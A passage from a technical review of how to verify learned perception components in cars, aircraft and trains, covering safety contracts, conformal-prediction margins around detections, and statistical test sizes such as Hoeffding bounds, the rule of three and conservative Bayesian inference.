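where *A*(*x*) means that the input *x* satisfies the assumptions, *G* that the output of the network *f* satisfies the guarantees, and *r* is the target. An assumption might be that street furniture or a baby stroller can hide part of a pedestrian, and a guarantee that the network still detects the person.

A contract is useful because it divides the work. The team responsible for the network has to show that the guarantees hold, while the team responsible for the vehicle has to show that the assumptions are true and that the guarantees are strong enough. But a contract does not itself determine the acceptable error rates. The contract that Burton and colleagues give for a pedestrian detector leaves the limits as variables, requiring fewer than FN per cent false negatives and FP per cent false positives per frame. Whether these limits make the vehicle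 safe is left to a separate argument at system level.

Even a guarantee can be worded too loosely. Burton and colleagues require the network to detect a pedestrian when a given percentage of the body is hidden, without specifying which part. They masked the lower half of the pedestrians in 383 street pictures and examined ten groups of internal signals in the network. Each group was active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases with the legs visible, but in 25 per cent or fewer with the legs hidden. Detecting two people who are equally hidden can therefore be very different tasks for the network.

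In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) supply the calculation the contract leaves open. They assume that all other parts of the vehicle work as designed, and bound the probability of a crash caused by wrong perception. They divide this bound among dangerous situations, reserving part of it for situations the hazard analysis overlooked. For each situation, they multiply three quantities: how often it occurs, how often the component makes a dangerous series of errors in it, and how often such a series ends in a crash. They then split the error rate by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or crowds.

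Salay and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A network called PointPillars detects objects from laser scans at ten frames a second. They found from simulation and physics that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software behind the network keeps a vehicle in memory until the network has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The network therefore has to miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a dangerous interruption, and the longest approach lasts 55 frames. They conservatively assume that any 14 misses cause a crash, even if they are not consecutive, and apply the binomial formula to miss rates measured on KITTI, a public set of driving scenes from a German city.

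| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound at 99% confidence | Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The tracker provides most of the protection. Without it, five misses would be enough under the same way of counting, and the probability for an ordinary scene would be about 0.3.

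Crowded scenes make up only about 4 per cent of the total but contribute almost nine tenths of the combined bound of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The network's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowds than elsewhere, but their bound is high because it rests on only 67 frames. At the measured rate of 0.045, the formula would give about 1 in 10 million. More pictures of crowds might therefore improve the result far more than a better network would.

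Salay and colleagues obtain a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, this amounts to one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The real rate should be far lower, since the calculation assumes that every intersection has a stopped vehicle and that the car always approaches at the speed limit. Still, the example shows that a small probability can mislead without its unit, because 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ alone looks close to aviation's limit for hazardous failures.

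The example also assumes that misses are independent, but Salay and colleagues point out that this isn't always true. Raindrops disturb each frame separately, so errors in rain can reasonably count as independent. But a car's paint reflects the laser equally badly in every frame, so a network that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. They propose a different formula for each condition, which improves on Pai's single formula because errors that persist through an approach are no longer averaged over many frames. This requires knowing the conditions in advance and having data on each.

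### Requirements taken from human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) take a different approach in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They require that the network be unaffected by any change to an image that does not affect human judgement. To find out how much change people tolerate, they altered images in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and brightness. They then showed the images to about 2,000 participants for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each contained a car. They scored each change from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (complete loss of visual information) and looked for the point where human performance fell significantly.

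This point varied widely, from 0.48 for colour shifts to 0.98 for blur. It also depends on the pictures (for frost, it was 0.84 on a collection of detailed photographs and 0.61 on a collection of very small ones), so engineers would have to repeat the experiment for their own camera and scenes.

Hu and colleagues set two requirements for pictures altered within the tolerated range. The network must be at least as accurate on them as on the originals. It must also keep its original answers as consistently as it does when the change is barely visible. Engineers can check this second requirement without knowing the right answers. None of the 13 networks the researchers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence.

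That result is less damning than it sounds. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell by only 0.45 percentage points on noisy pictures. But the test requires 95 per cent confidence that accuracy does not fall at all. A network whose true accuracy stayed the same would fail such a test about 19 times in 20, because random variation in the sample usually makes it impossible to rule out a small loss. A requirement that allowed a stated loss, such as half a percentage point, would be much easier to verify. Hu and colleagues also note that nobody had trained these networks on pictures covering the full range.

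A larger weakness is that the requirements are relative. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 recognises a third of the original pictures and a third of the brightened ones, which satisfies the accuracy requirement because the two rates are equal. A sign detector that missed two out of three signs in all conditions would also satisfy it. The method therefore cannot replace an error rate derived from a safety objective.

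Defining the images to which that rate applies can help. Pai's limit of 0.1 is an average over the ODD, so a designer could meet it more easily by excluding frost and glare from the ODD. But the warning exists to help a distracted pilot, so it should work in any conditions where an attentive pilot would have seen the sign. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues could establish the range of those conditions, and designers would then have to meet the required miss rate across that whole range.

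## How can measured errors set the size of a physical margin?

An error rate counts each answer as right or wrong, but many of a network's outputs are measurements, whose errors vary in size. A detector may draw a box a few pixels too narrow around a car, or a landing system may misjudge its position by half a metre. Engineers can measure how large a finished network's errors are and make the rest of the system keep that much extra distance, without having to set a limit on the errors in advance.

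### Widening the box around an object

The software that plans a car's path treats the space outside the boxes around detected objects as free. If a box leaves out the corner of a truck, the car may steer into it. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much a box must be enlarged to guarantee that it contains the whole object.

They measure the match between the predicted box and the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. If the IoU never falls below a value *t*, the predicted box will always contain the object once its width and height are multiplied by

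$$k = \frac{2-t}{t}$$

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the predicted box has the right height but covers only a fraction *t* of the object's length *l*, all at one end. The box's half-width is *tl*/2. Because the box grows equally on both sides of its centre, its half-width has to increase by the uncovered length, (1 − *t*)*l*. Dividing the new half-width by the old one gives *k*.

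Schuster and colleagues compared this factor with the widening that YOLOv5, a common detector, needed for cars in a small set of simulated road scenes.

| Lowest IoU | Worst-case factor | Largest factor needed in the data | Average factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 4.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

At an IoU of at least 0.5, the average box needed to be only about 8 per cent wider, but the worst needed to be more than twice as wide, which is ten standard deviations above the average. A margin of six standard deviations would be extremely cautious if the errors followed a normal distribution, but it gives a factor of 1.78, which would have been too small for the car in the worst box.

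Path planners usually keep some clearance already, and designers can subtract it from the enlargement. This helps little when the boxes are inaccurate. With half a metre of clearance on each side, the enlargement factor falls only from 3 to 2.87 for the widest view of the largest car that German law allows. If the IoU never fell below 0.9, a clearance of 0.82 m would be enough without enlargement.

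The geometric guarantee holds only if its assumption about the IoU is true, and nobody can check that in service because the true box is unknown. If the detector misses an object, there is also no box to enlarge. Engineers therefore still need a statistical method to find out how often a given margin will be too small.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives a margin from measured errors without assuming a bell curve or anything about how the network works. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

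1. Train the network and fix its parameters.
2. Hold out *n* examples, called calibration data, that played no part in training.
3. Compute an error score for each, such as the number of metres between the estimated and the true distance.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
5. Choose an acceptable failure probability α, and use the score of rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

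With 999 examples and an α of 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Nine of the measured errors are larger than the margin, and a new error will exceed it with a probability of at most 1 per cent.

This works if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 990 of them it stays within the margin. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the general rule that a new score is no larger than the *k*-th smallest of *n* calibration scores with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1).

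The rank cannot be higher than *n*, because there are only *n* scores. A finite margin therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 99 for an α of 0.01 and 99,999 for an α of 1 in 100,000. With exactly that many examples, the margin equals the largest error in the set, so a single mislabelled picture could determine it. The limit Pai derived for the sign detector, a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per encounter, requires at least 4,999 encounters.

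The probability of 1 per cent is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new calibration data. A particular set of 999 examples may contain few large errors, which makes the margin too small. If the examples are independent, the true failure rate is above 1 per cent in nearly half of all calibrations, and above about 1.6 per cent in one out of twenty. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that their margin fails at most 1 per cent of the time can use rank 995 instead of 990, which makes the margin wider.

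### Railway signals and runways

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, applied the method to pictures from films shot in the cabs of French trains. They used 700 pictures for calibration and set α to 0.1. Before they added margins, only 10.6 per cent of the signals that the network detected lay entirely inside their boxes. Any of the four sides of a box can be misplaced, so they ran the procedure once per side with a quarter of α. With a fixed margin in pixels, 92.1 per cent of the detected signals in the test pictures lay entirely inside their boxes. With a margin proportional to the size of the box, 89.4 per cent did, and the boxes covered 2.26 times their original area.

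Dividing α by four makes the boxes larger than necessary. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a larger study by the same team, used a single score per box, the largest of the four errors. For one detector, DiffusionDet, the boxes had to grow by a factor of only 1.53 in width and height, compared with 1.88 before.

These results cover only signals that the network detects, which can make a poor detector look good. A version of YOLOv5 trained on the railway pictures needed the smallest enlargement, about 1.33, because it detected few signals but placed its boxes accurately. Andéol and colleagues then included the undetected signals and required the boxes to cover at least three quarters of the signals in 90 per cent of pictures. To meet this, the same network needed boxes 26 times as wide and high. No enlargement was enough for two detectors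 without railway training, because in too many pictures they drew no box.

The size of the margin also depends heavily on the exact wording of the requirement. DiffusionDet's boxes had to grow by a factor of 9.8 to meet the requirement just described. The factor was 3.2 when the boxes had to cover 90 per cent of signals completely, on average over the pictures, and 1.6 when they had to cover 90 per cent of the signals' area.

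*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts the space that moving objects will occupy, treats a missing prediction as an infinite error. If the share of missing predictions in the calibration data exceeds α, the margin is infinite too. Enlarging boxes corrects inaccurate detections but cannot make up for missed ones, so a sign detector that misses one image in ten, the rate Pai requires, cannot have a finite margin for single images at an α much below 0.1.

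In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues worked with Airbus on a landing system that crops the camera image to the detected box, finds the runway's corners in the crop and calculates the aircraft's position from them. A box that is too small cuts off corners, and one that is too large makes the corners harder to locate precisely. Their two detectors had average precisions of 97 and 98 per cent by the usual measure, but about 1 per cent when a detection counted only if the box contained the whole runway. With α set to 0.3, the margins added to the boxes averaged 7 to 12 pixels, and 74 to 77 per cent of the widened boxes contained the runway.

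This demonstrates the method, but a box that cuts off part of the runway in one image out of four would hardly be acceptable in a landing system. The railway study used a stricter α of 0.1, but Andéol and colleagues still think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach a low enough level of risk.

Engineers also have to convert a margin in pixels into metres, and the result depends on distance. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, ten pixels correspond to 10 cm at a distance of 10 m, but to 1 m at 100 m. A margin of 20 per cent of the box's width is 40 cm at any distance for a car two metres wide.

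### What wide margins cost

Suppose an automated car is overtaking a car in the next lane, whose centre is 3.5 m to the side. Both cars are 1.8 m wide. Multiplying the other car's width by 3, the worst-case factor for an IoU of 0.5, makes the path planner treat it as 5.4 m wide. Its near edge is then only 0.8 m from the middle of the automated car's lane, so the automated car no longer fits past. The automated car would brake for every car it tried to overtake, and needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

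In the aircraft braking system, a wide margin leaves time for fewer images. Suppose the system estimated its distance from the sign and needed a margin of 5 m to allow for the error. This would reduce the 18.9 m left over at full taxiing speed to 13.9 m, enough for nine images instead of twelve. If the component still needed six detections and the network missed one image in ten, it would fail in about 8 encounters in 1,000, some 40 times the objective, even if the images were independent.

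Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had even less room for margins in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*. In their simulation, a fighter steers a probe into a basket 1.1 m across that trails behind a tanker. The controller may plan to arrive at most 39 cm to either side of the basket's centre. Conformal prediction with an α of 0.1 gave a sideways margin of 11.8 cm for errors in the estimated position. Gusts and the fighter's response to commands needed about another 27 cm, leaving a target of roughly 3 mm on either side.

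With both margins, the probe arrived within 30 cm of the centre in 45 of 50 approaches, compared with 34 with neither, but the controller had to roll the aircraft about twice as much. The conformal margin alone raised the number only to 38, which could be chance. Another 4 mm of margin would have left no target, so this design practically cannot use an α stricter than 0.1.

Some systems compute a new margin for each image. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from satellite navigation to an aircraft that finds its position from the corners of a runway. The "protection level" is a bound on the position error that should hold, with a specified probability, even if the network has misplaced a corner and nobody has noticed. If the bound exceeds the largest error that is safe for the landing, the crew must rely on other instruments.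 An overly wide bound is still safe, but it makes the system unavailable more often. Unlike conformal prediction, this method assumes bell-shaped errors and a fixed list of possible faults. Without a restriction on the faults, the bound would be infinite.

### Why an average can hide a dangerous condition

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all conditions in the calibration data. If 1 per cent of the pictures show a wet runway at dusk and α is 0.01, the margin could be too small for all of those pictures and still meet the guarantee, as long as it was large enough for all the others.

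Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect with conformal risk control, a related method that limits an average loss such as the share of missed objects. They used it to set the score threshold below which a road detector discards a box, and allowed the detector to miss 20 per cent of objects. With a single threshold calibrated on a mixture of fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

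Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but false alarms ranged from 1.6 to 6.2 per image in the four kinds of bad weather, and from 43 to 117 at night on a second set of pictures. A car that braked for even a small fraction of these would be unusable. The system also has to identify which condition it is in, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera image failed. They could not have set a much lower limit on misses either, because the detector drew no box, at any threshold, for 11 to 18 per cent of objects.

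Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting designers choose λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The system would keep a box if its estimated probability of containing a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), or about 9 per cent for a λ of 10. This makes the trade-off explicit, but gives up the guarantee without a separate calibration, which the researchers plan to add. The estimated probabilities can also be wrong in bad weather. In fog, 17 per cent of the boxes with estimates near the 9 per cent threshold contained real objects.

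Exchangeability can also fail when all the data come from similar conditions. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable. Their 481 calibration samples come from only seven simulated flights, flown with a different controller, and samples from the same flight resemble each other. On one further flight, 90.6 per cent of the errors stayed within the margin, close to the 90 per cent target, but a single flight is weak evidence. If each flight counted as one example, seven flights could not support any α below one eighth, and an α of 0.1 would need at least nine flights. *Predictive Semantic Safety* avoids the problem by splitting its data into complete trajectories and bounding all the errors within a trajectory at once.

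### Guarantees for each condition

The simplest remedy is to run split conformal prediction separately for each condition, an approach that *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) traces to the mathematician Vladimir Vovk. Each condition then needs at least 1/α − 1 examples of its own. For an α of 0.01, that is at least 99 pictures of a wet runway at dusk. If such pictures make up 1 per cent of the total, a team collecting at random would need about 9,900 pictures to get 99 of them. For an α of 1 in 100,000, it would need about ten million. Teams can reduce the total by seeking out wet evenings, which they also have to do when they test each condition class.

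Separate calibration requires groups that do not overlap, but a picture can belong to both "wet" and "dusk". *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that gives every group in a finite collection exactly the chosen success rate, even if the groups overlap. The method cannot make up for missing examples, so the margin for a rare group may still be extremely wide. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the method also has to solve a new fitting problem for every input. That would be a burden for a component that must judge ten images a second.

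*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* avoids this calculation in service, but the success rate in each group is only approximately right. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The paper cites a result by Areces and colleagues (2024) that no method can guarantee the error will shrink faster.

Rare groups need the most data. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound in which the possible shortfall in a group's success rate is inversely proportional to how often the group occurs. With ten groups and a million examples, this bound gives no guarantee for a group that makes up 1 per cent of use. The paper later tightens the bound, and real margins may perform much better than such bounds suggest, but a designer cannot guarantee that they will.

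If the calibration data contain no examples of a group, even the average guarantee may be impossible. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers systems that meet groups in different proportions in service than in the calibration data. It proves that if the missing groups make up more than α of use, no method can give a useful margin without further assumptions about the data. With an α of 0.01, a system never calibrated on snow would need an infinite margin if 2 per cent of its encounters were snowy. If only 0.5 per cent were snowy, the margin would be finite, but it could fail in every snowy encounter without breaking the guarantee.

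## How many test samples does a given margin require?

Conformal prediction computes a margin from the examples a team already has. A team that has instead derived its margin from a safety objective needs to know how many examples to collect. For the aircraft's sign detector, the test has to distinguish a network at the required rate of 0.1 misses per image from one at the tolerated rate of 0.124. This takes from about 1,800 to more than 26,000 images, depending on the formula and on which mistakes the testers want to avoid.

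### Telling 0.1 from 0.124

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent results is likely to be from its true value. If the measured miss rate may be wrong by more than a tolerance ε with a probability of at most δ, the test needs

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent images. Pai chooses a δ of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.012, which is half the gap between the two rates. The logarithm of 2,000 is 7.60, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,393 images. If the network misses 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The other half of the gap remains in reserve.

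If the tolerance were the whole gap of 0.024, 6,599 images would be enough. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images needed, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of images.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives two formulas for pass-or-fail tests that use the expected error rate. The first answers the same question as Pai's and gives about 7,500 images for a miss rate near 0.1, a tolerance of 0.012 and a δ of 0.001. Pai's figure from Hoeffding's inequality is 26,393, about three and a half times as many, mainly because the inequality must also hold for a network that misses half of all images. The variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a miss rate of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.1. Pai acknowledges that the figure is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would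 reduce it.

Wiesbrock's second formula is for a test that only has to accept or reject the network. In the notation of the braking example it is

$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_a\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₀ is the tolerated rate of 0.124 and *p*₁ the required rate of 0.1. The values *z*ₐ and *z*ᵣ come from the normal distribution and depend on the two risks the testers accept. A risk of 0.001 of accepting a network at the tolerated rate gives a *z*ₐ of 3.09, and a risk of 0.1 of rejecting a network at the required rate gives a *z*ᵣ of 1.28. The test then needs 3,418 images, and the network passes if it misses no more than 364 of them, or 10.7 per cent.

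This is less than half of 7,500 because the test uses the whole gap and rejects a good network one time in ten. Testers could use about 1,800 images and keep the same protection against a bad network by setting the pass mark at exactly 10 per cent. But a network that just met the requirement would then fail half the time, and its developers would not know whether to improve it or repeat the test.

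A network with a lower true miss rate also needs fewer test images. At a rate of 0.08, about 965 images would be enough for the same two risks, compared with about 14,000 at 0.112. A team short of labelled images may therefore gain more from training the network further than from collecting more images.

Testers have to fix the number of images in advance. Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a fixed sample size. Someone who checks the result after every hundred images and stops at the first pass gives a bad network many chances to pass by luck. Their tool for testing programs uses a different kind of bound, which holds no matter when the tester stops.

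### Why the formula fails for training data

Pai offers the Hoeffding calculation for both the training and the test data, but it is valid only for the test data. The inequality assumes that the network was fixed before the images were drawn, whereas training adjusts the network to make few errors on those particular images. A network that had memorised 26,393 training images would miss no signs in them but might still miss every sign at a new airport.

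One correction counts the networks that training could have produced. With *M* candidates, any of which might do well on the training images by luck, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2*M*/δ). This is the union bound, which Pai names alongside Hoeffding's inequality, although the printed formula omits *M*. For a choice among 1,000 networks, the number of images rises only to about 50,400. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so the formula requires 77 billion images.

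Learning theory has less wasteful ways of counting networks. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a type of network is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Bounds based on it ignore differences between networks that label inputs identically. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) considers such bounds for a camera-based landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the FAA. Drawing on an earlier report by Daedalean and EASA, it concludes that VC bounds for deep networks are usually vacuous, meaning that they either need too much data or allow an error larger than the largest possible one.

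Real networks do much better than these worst cases. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* reports early experiments with networks trained on simple functions, in which average performance was sometimes significantly better than the VC bound. This is encouraging for developers but doesn't give them a guarantee.

PAC-Bayes bounds come closer. Roughly, they depend on how much training had to change a starting guess made without the data, so they are tighter for networks that can be compressed or that tolerate small changes to their parameters. But Balduzzi and colleagues cite one of these newer bounds that guarantees little more than 5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network whose measured accuracy was 65 per cent. They recommend using test data to support claims about performance, and bounds based on training data to check for networks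 that are too complex.

Therefore, no usable formula gives the number of training images needed for a margin of 0.024. Developers have to train the network, measure its performance and collect more images until it is good enough, then show that it is on images they did not use in that process.

### Tests without a failure

A few thousand images can be enough to test the limit of 0.1 misses per image, because misses are common at that rate. The component's other limit, 2 failures in 10,000 encounters, is much stricter. Ray and Thakkar note that a failure on one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear, so a test of a good component may well end with no failures.

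Such a result still has a clear meaning. If the component fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent encounters all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the test must be long enough that a component failing at rate *p* would get through it at most 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

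This rule of three requires the braking system to complete about 15,000 encounters without a failure, which produce 180,000 images. Collecting these encounters at two signs per four-hour flight would take 30,000 flight hours, although a test team could collect them faster by taxiing past signs repeatedly. The requirement rises to about 23,700 encounters if the system fails once and 31,500 if it fails twice.

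A component that is good enough can still fail this test. At the required miss rate, the binomial model predicts a failure rate of a quarter of the limit. A component with that failure rate would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one failure in 15,000 encounters. To give it a 90 per cent chance of passing, the team would have to plan for about 46,000 encounters and allow up to four failures.

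Testers also need to know how the system will be used before they can turn a clean record into a claim about risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from testing whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. The task has four steps, and the agent has failed ten times at each, which is the safe outcome. The testers want to show, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The record supports this for up to 169 attempts at single steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

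### One failure in a billion hours

The same rule applied to aviation's safety objectives gives the following test times, assuming that failures occur independently at a constant rate.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one aircraft flying continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
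| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Only the first two rows matter for learned components in the near future. A test programme could verify a minor objective. Verifying a major one would occupy 34 aircraft for a year, and the team would have to start again if it retrained the network.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an ordinary software system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years. The paper also rejects running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because showing that the programs fail independently at such low rates would take just as much testing.

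Littlewood and Strigini show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for *t* hours without failing, an assessor who knows nothing else about it can give it only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a forecast for roughly the next thousand. An assessor who expects a billion failure-free hours after such a short test must have expected nearly that many before the test began.

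*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, however low that rate is. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

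A fleet can now drive the smallest of these distances, 275 million miles, though all of them seemed out of reach in 2016. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reported that it had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. At the two million miles a week it was already driving in 2025, its total would have passed 275 million by late 2026.

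That doesn't complete the demonstration, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. By early 2025, at least two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car. Other road users started both crashes, but the human rate counts every crash death regardless of who caused it, so these deaths count too. With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo's miles also come from a few cities and many versions of the software, while the human rate covers all American roads.

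### Starting from what the assessors already believe

The rule of three doesn't take into account what engineers know before the test. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, a test of that size would produce no failures at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, assessors need Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates) and updates it with the test results.

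Choosing the prior is difficult. When testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, whereas thousands of failures would outweigh it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the extra assumptions needed to complete a prior may lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning".

Both papers use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of belief, for instance that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the test had no failures, the worst prior places the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above the limit *p*, where an unacceptable component is hardest to expose. The confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

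$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For the braking system, *p* is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Suppose ε is a tenth of that. The next table gives the number of failure-free encounters needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Prior probability that the rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28,600 |
| 0.5 | 16,400 |
| 0.9 | 4,150 |
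| 0.95 | 0 |

The rule of three requires 15,000 samples, so the Bayesian calculation helps only assessors who are already fairly confident. Those who start at 95 per cent confidence need no testing, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Assessors can support their prior with evidence of a careful development process, good results in simulation or the record of an earlier version. A careful process is weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software.

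*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) judges that high prior confidence could reduce the road testing of automated vehicles to a feasible amount. It adds that every software version still needs some road testing, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next. A retrained network may detect more signs overall but miss some that its predecessor detected.

Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption and adds a second unknown, Λ, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If Λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. For the same overall failure rate, these runs begin a tenth as often as single failures would, so a long stretch without failure is much more likely to occur by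 chance. The rule of three then becomes roughly 3/(*p*(1 − Λ)), which raises the requirement from 15,000 encounters to 150,000. Consecutive encounters at one airport on one evening could easily be correlated in this way.

### Why a million files may count as 11,000

The same correction applies to images within an encounter. If an encounter supplies *m* images and the results for any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* images carry as much information about the average miss rate as

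$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 12 images per encounter and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,418 images of the accept-or-reject test come from 285 encounters and count as only 526. The team would need about 22,000 images from 1,850 encounters to make up for this. Alternatively, it could take one image at random from each of 3,418 encounters, which needs more taxiing but far less labelling.

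Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in most of their landing system's neural network outputs stayed correlated for about three seconds, on average over the approaches in the training data. At six images a second, 18 successive images therefore count as one independent image. They estimated that collecting a million test images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. Those million images would be equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones.

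At 30 images a second, the flying time falls to nine hours, but that covers only about 11,000 separate three-second intervals. The team would still need six weeks of labelling and would get a fifth of the information.

Some errors last much longer than three seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their calculation because the network's errors on it were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. When errors are biased like this, another thousand approaches to the same runway add almost no information. The evidence for a claim about runways in general therefore depends on how many different runways the test set contains, and the evidence for a claim about sign detection depends on how many different signs and airports it contains.

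A test set also gives weaker evidence each time developers use it. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of the sign detector to the 3,418-image test, all at the tolerated rate of 0.124. Each version has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes can be nearly 10 per cent. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, allow teams to test several models on one test set but warn that the guarantees may no longer hold unless teams control these tests carefully.

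The remedy takes little effort if the team plans for it. If the team allows a risk of 0.00001 per version instead of 0.001, a test of 100 versions needs about 5,600 images. This works only if the developers learn nothing from the test except that a version has failed. Once they look at the missed signs and add similar ones to the training data, the test set has become part of the training, and they need a new one.

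More test data does not reduce the damage done by wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. An error rate of that size, 0.033, is larger than the braking system's whole margin of 0.024.

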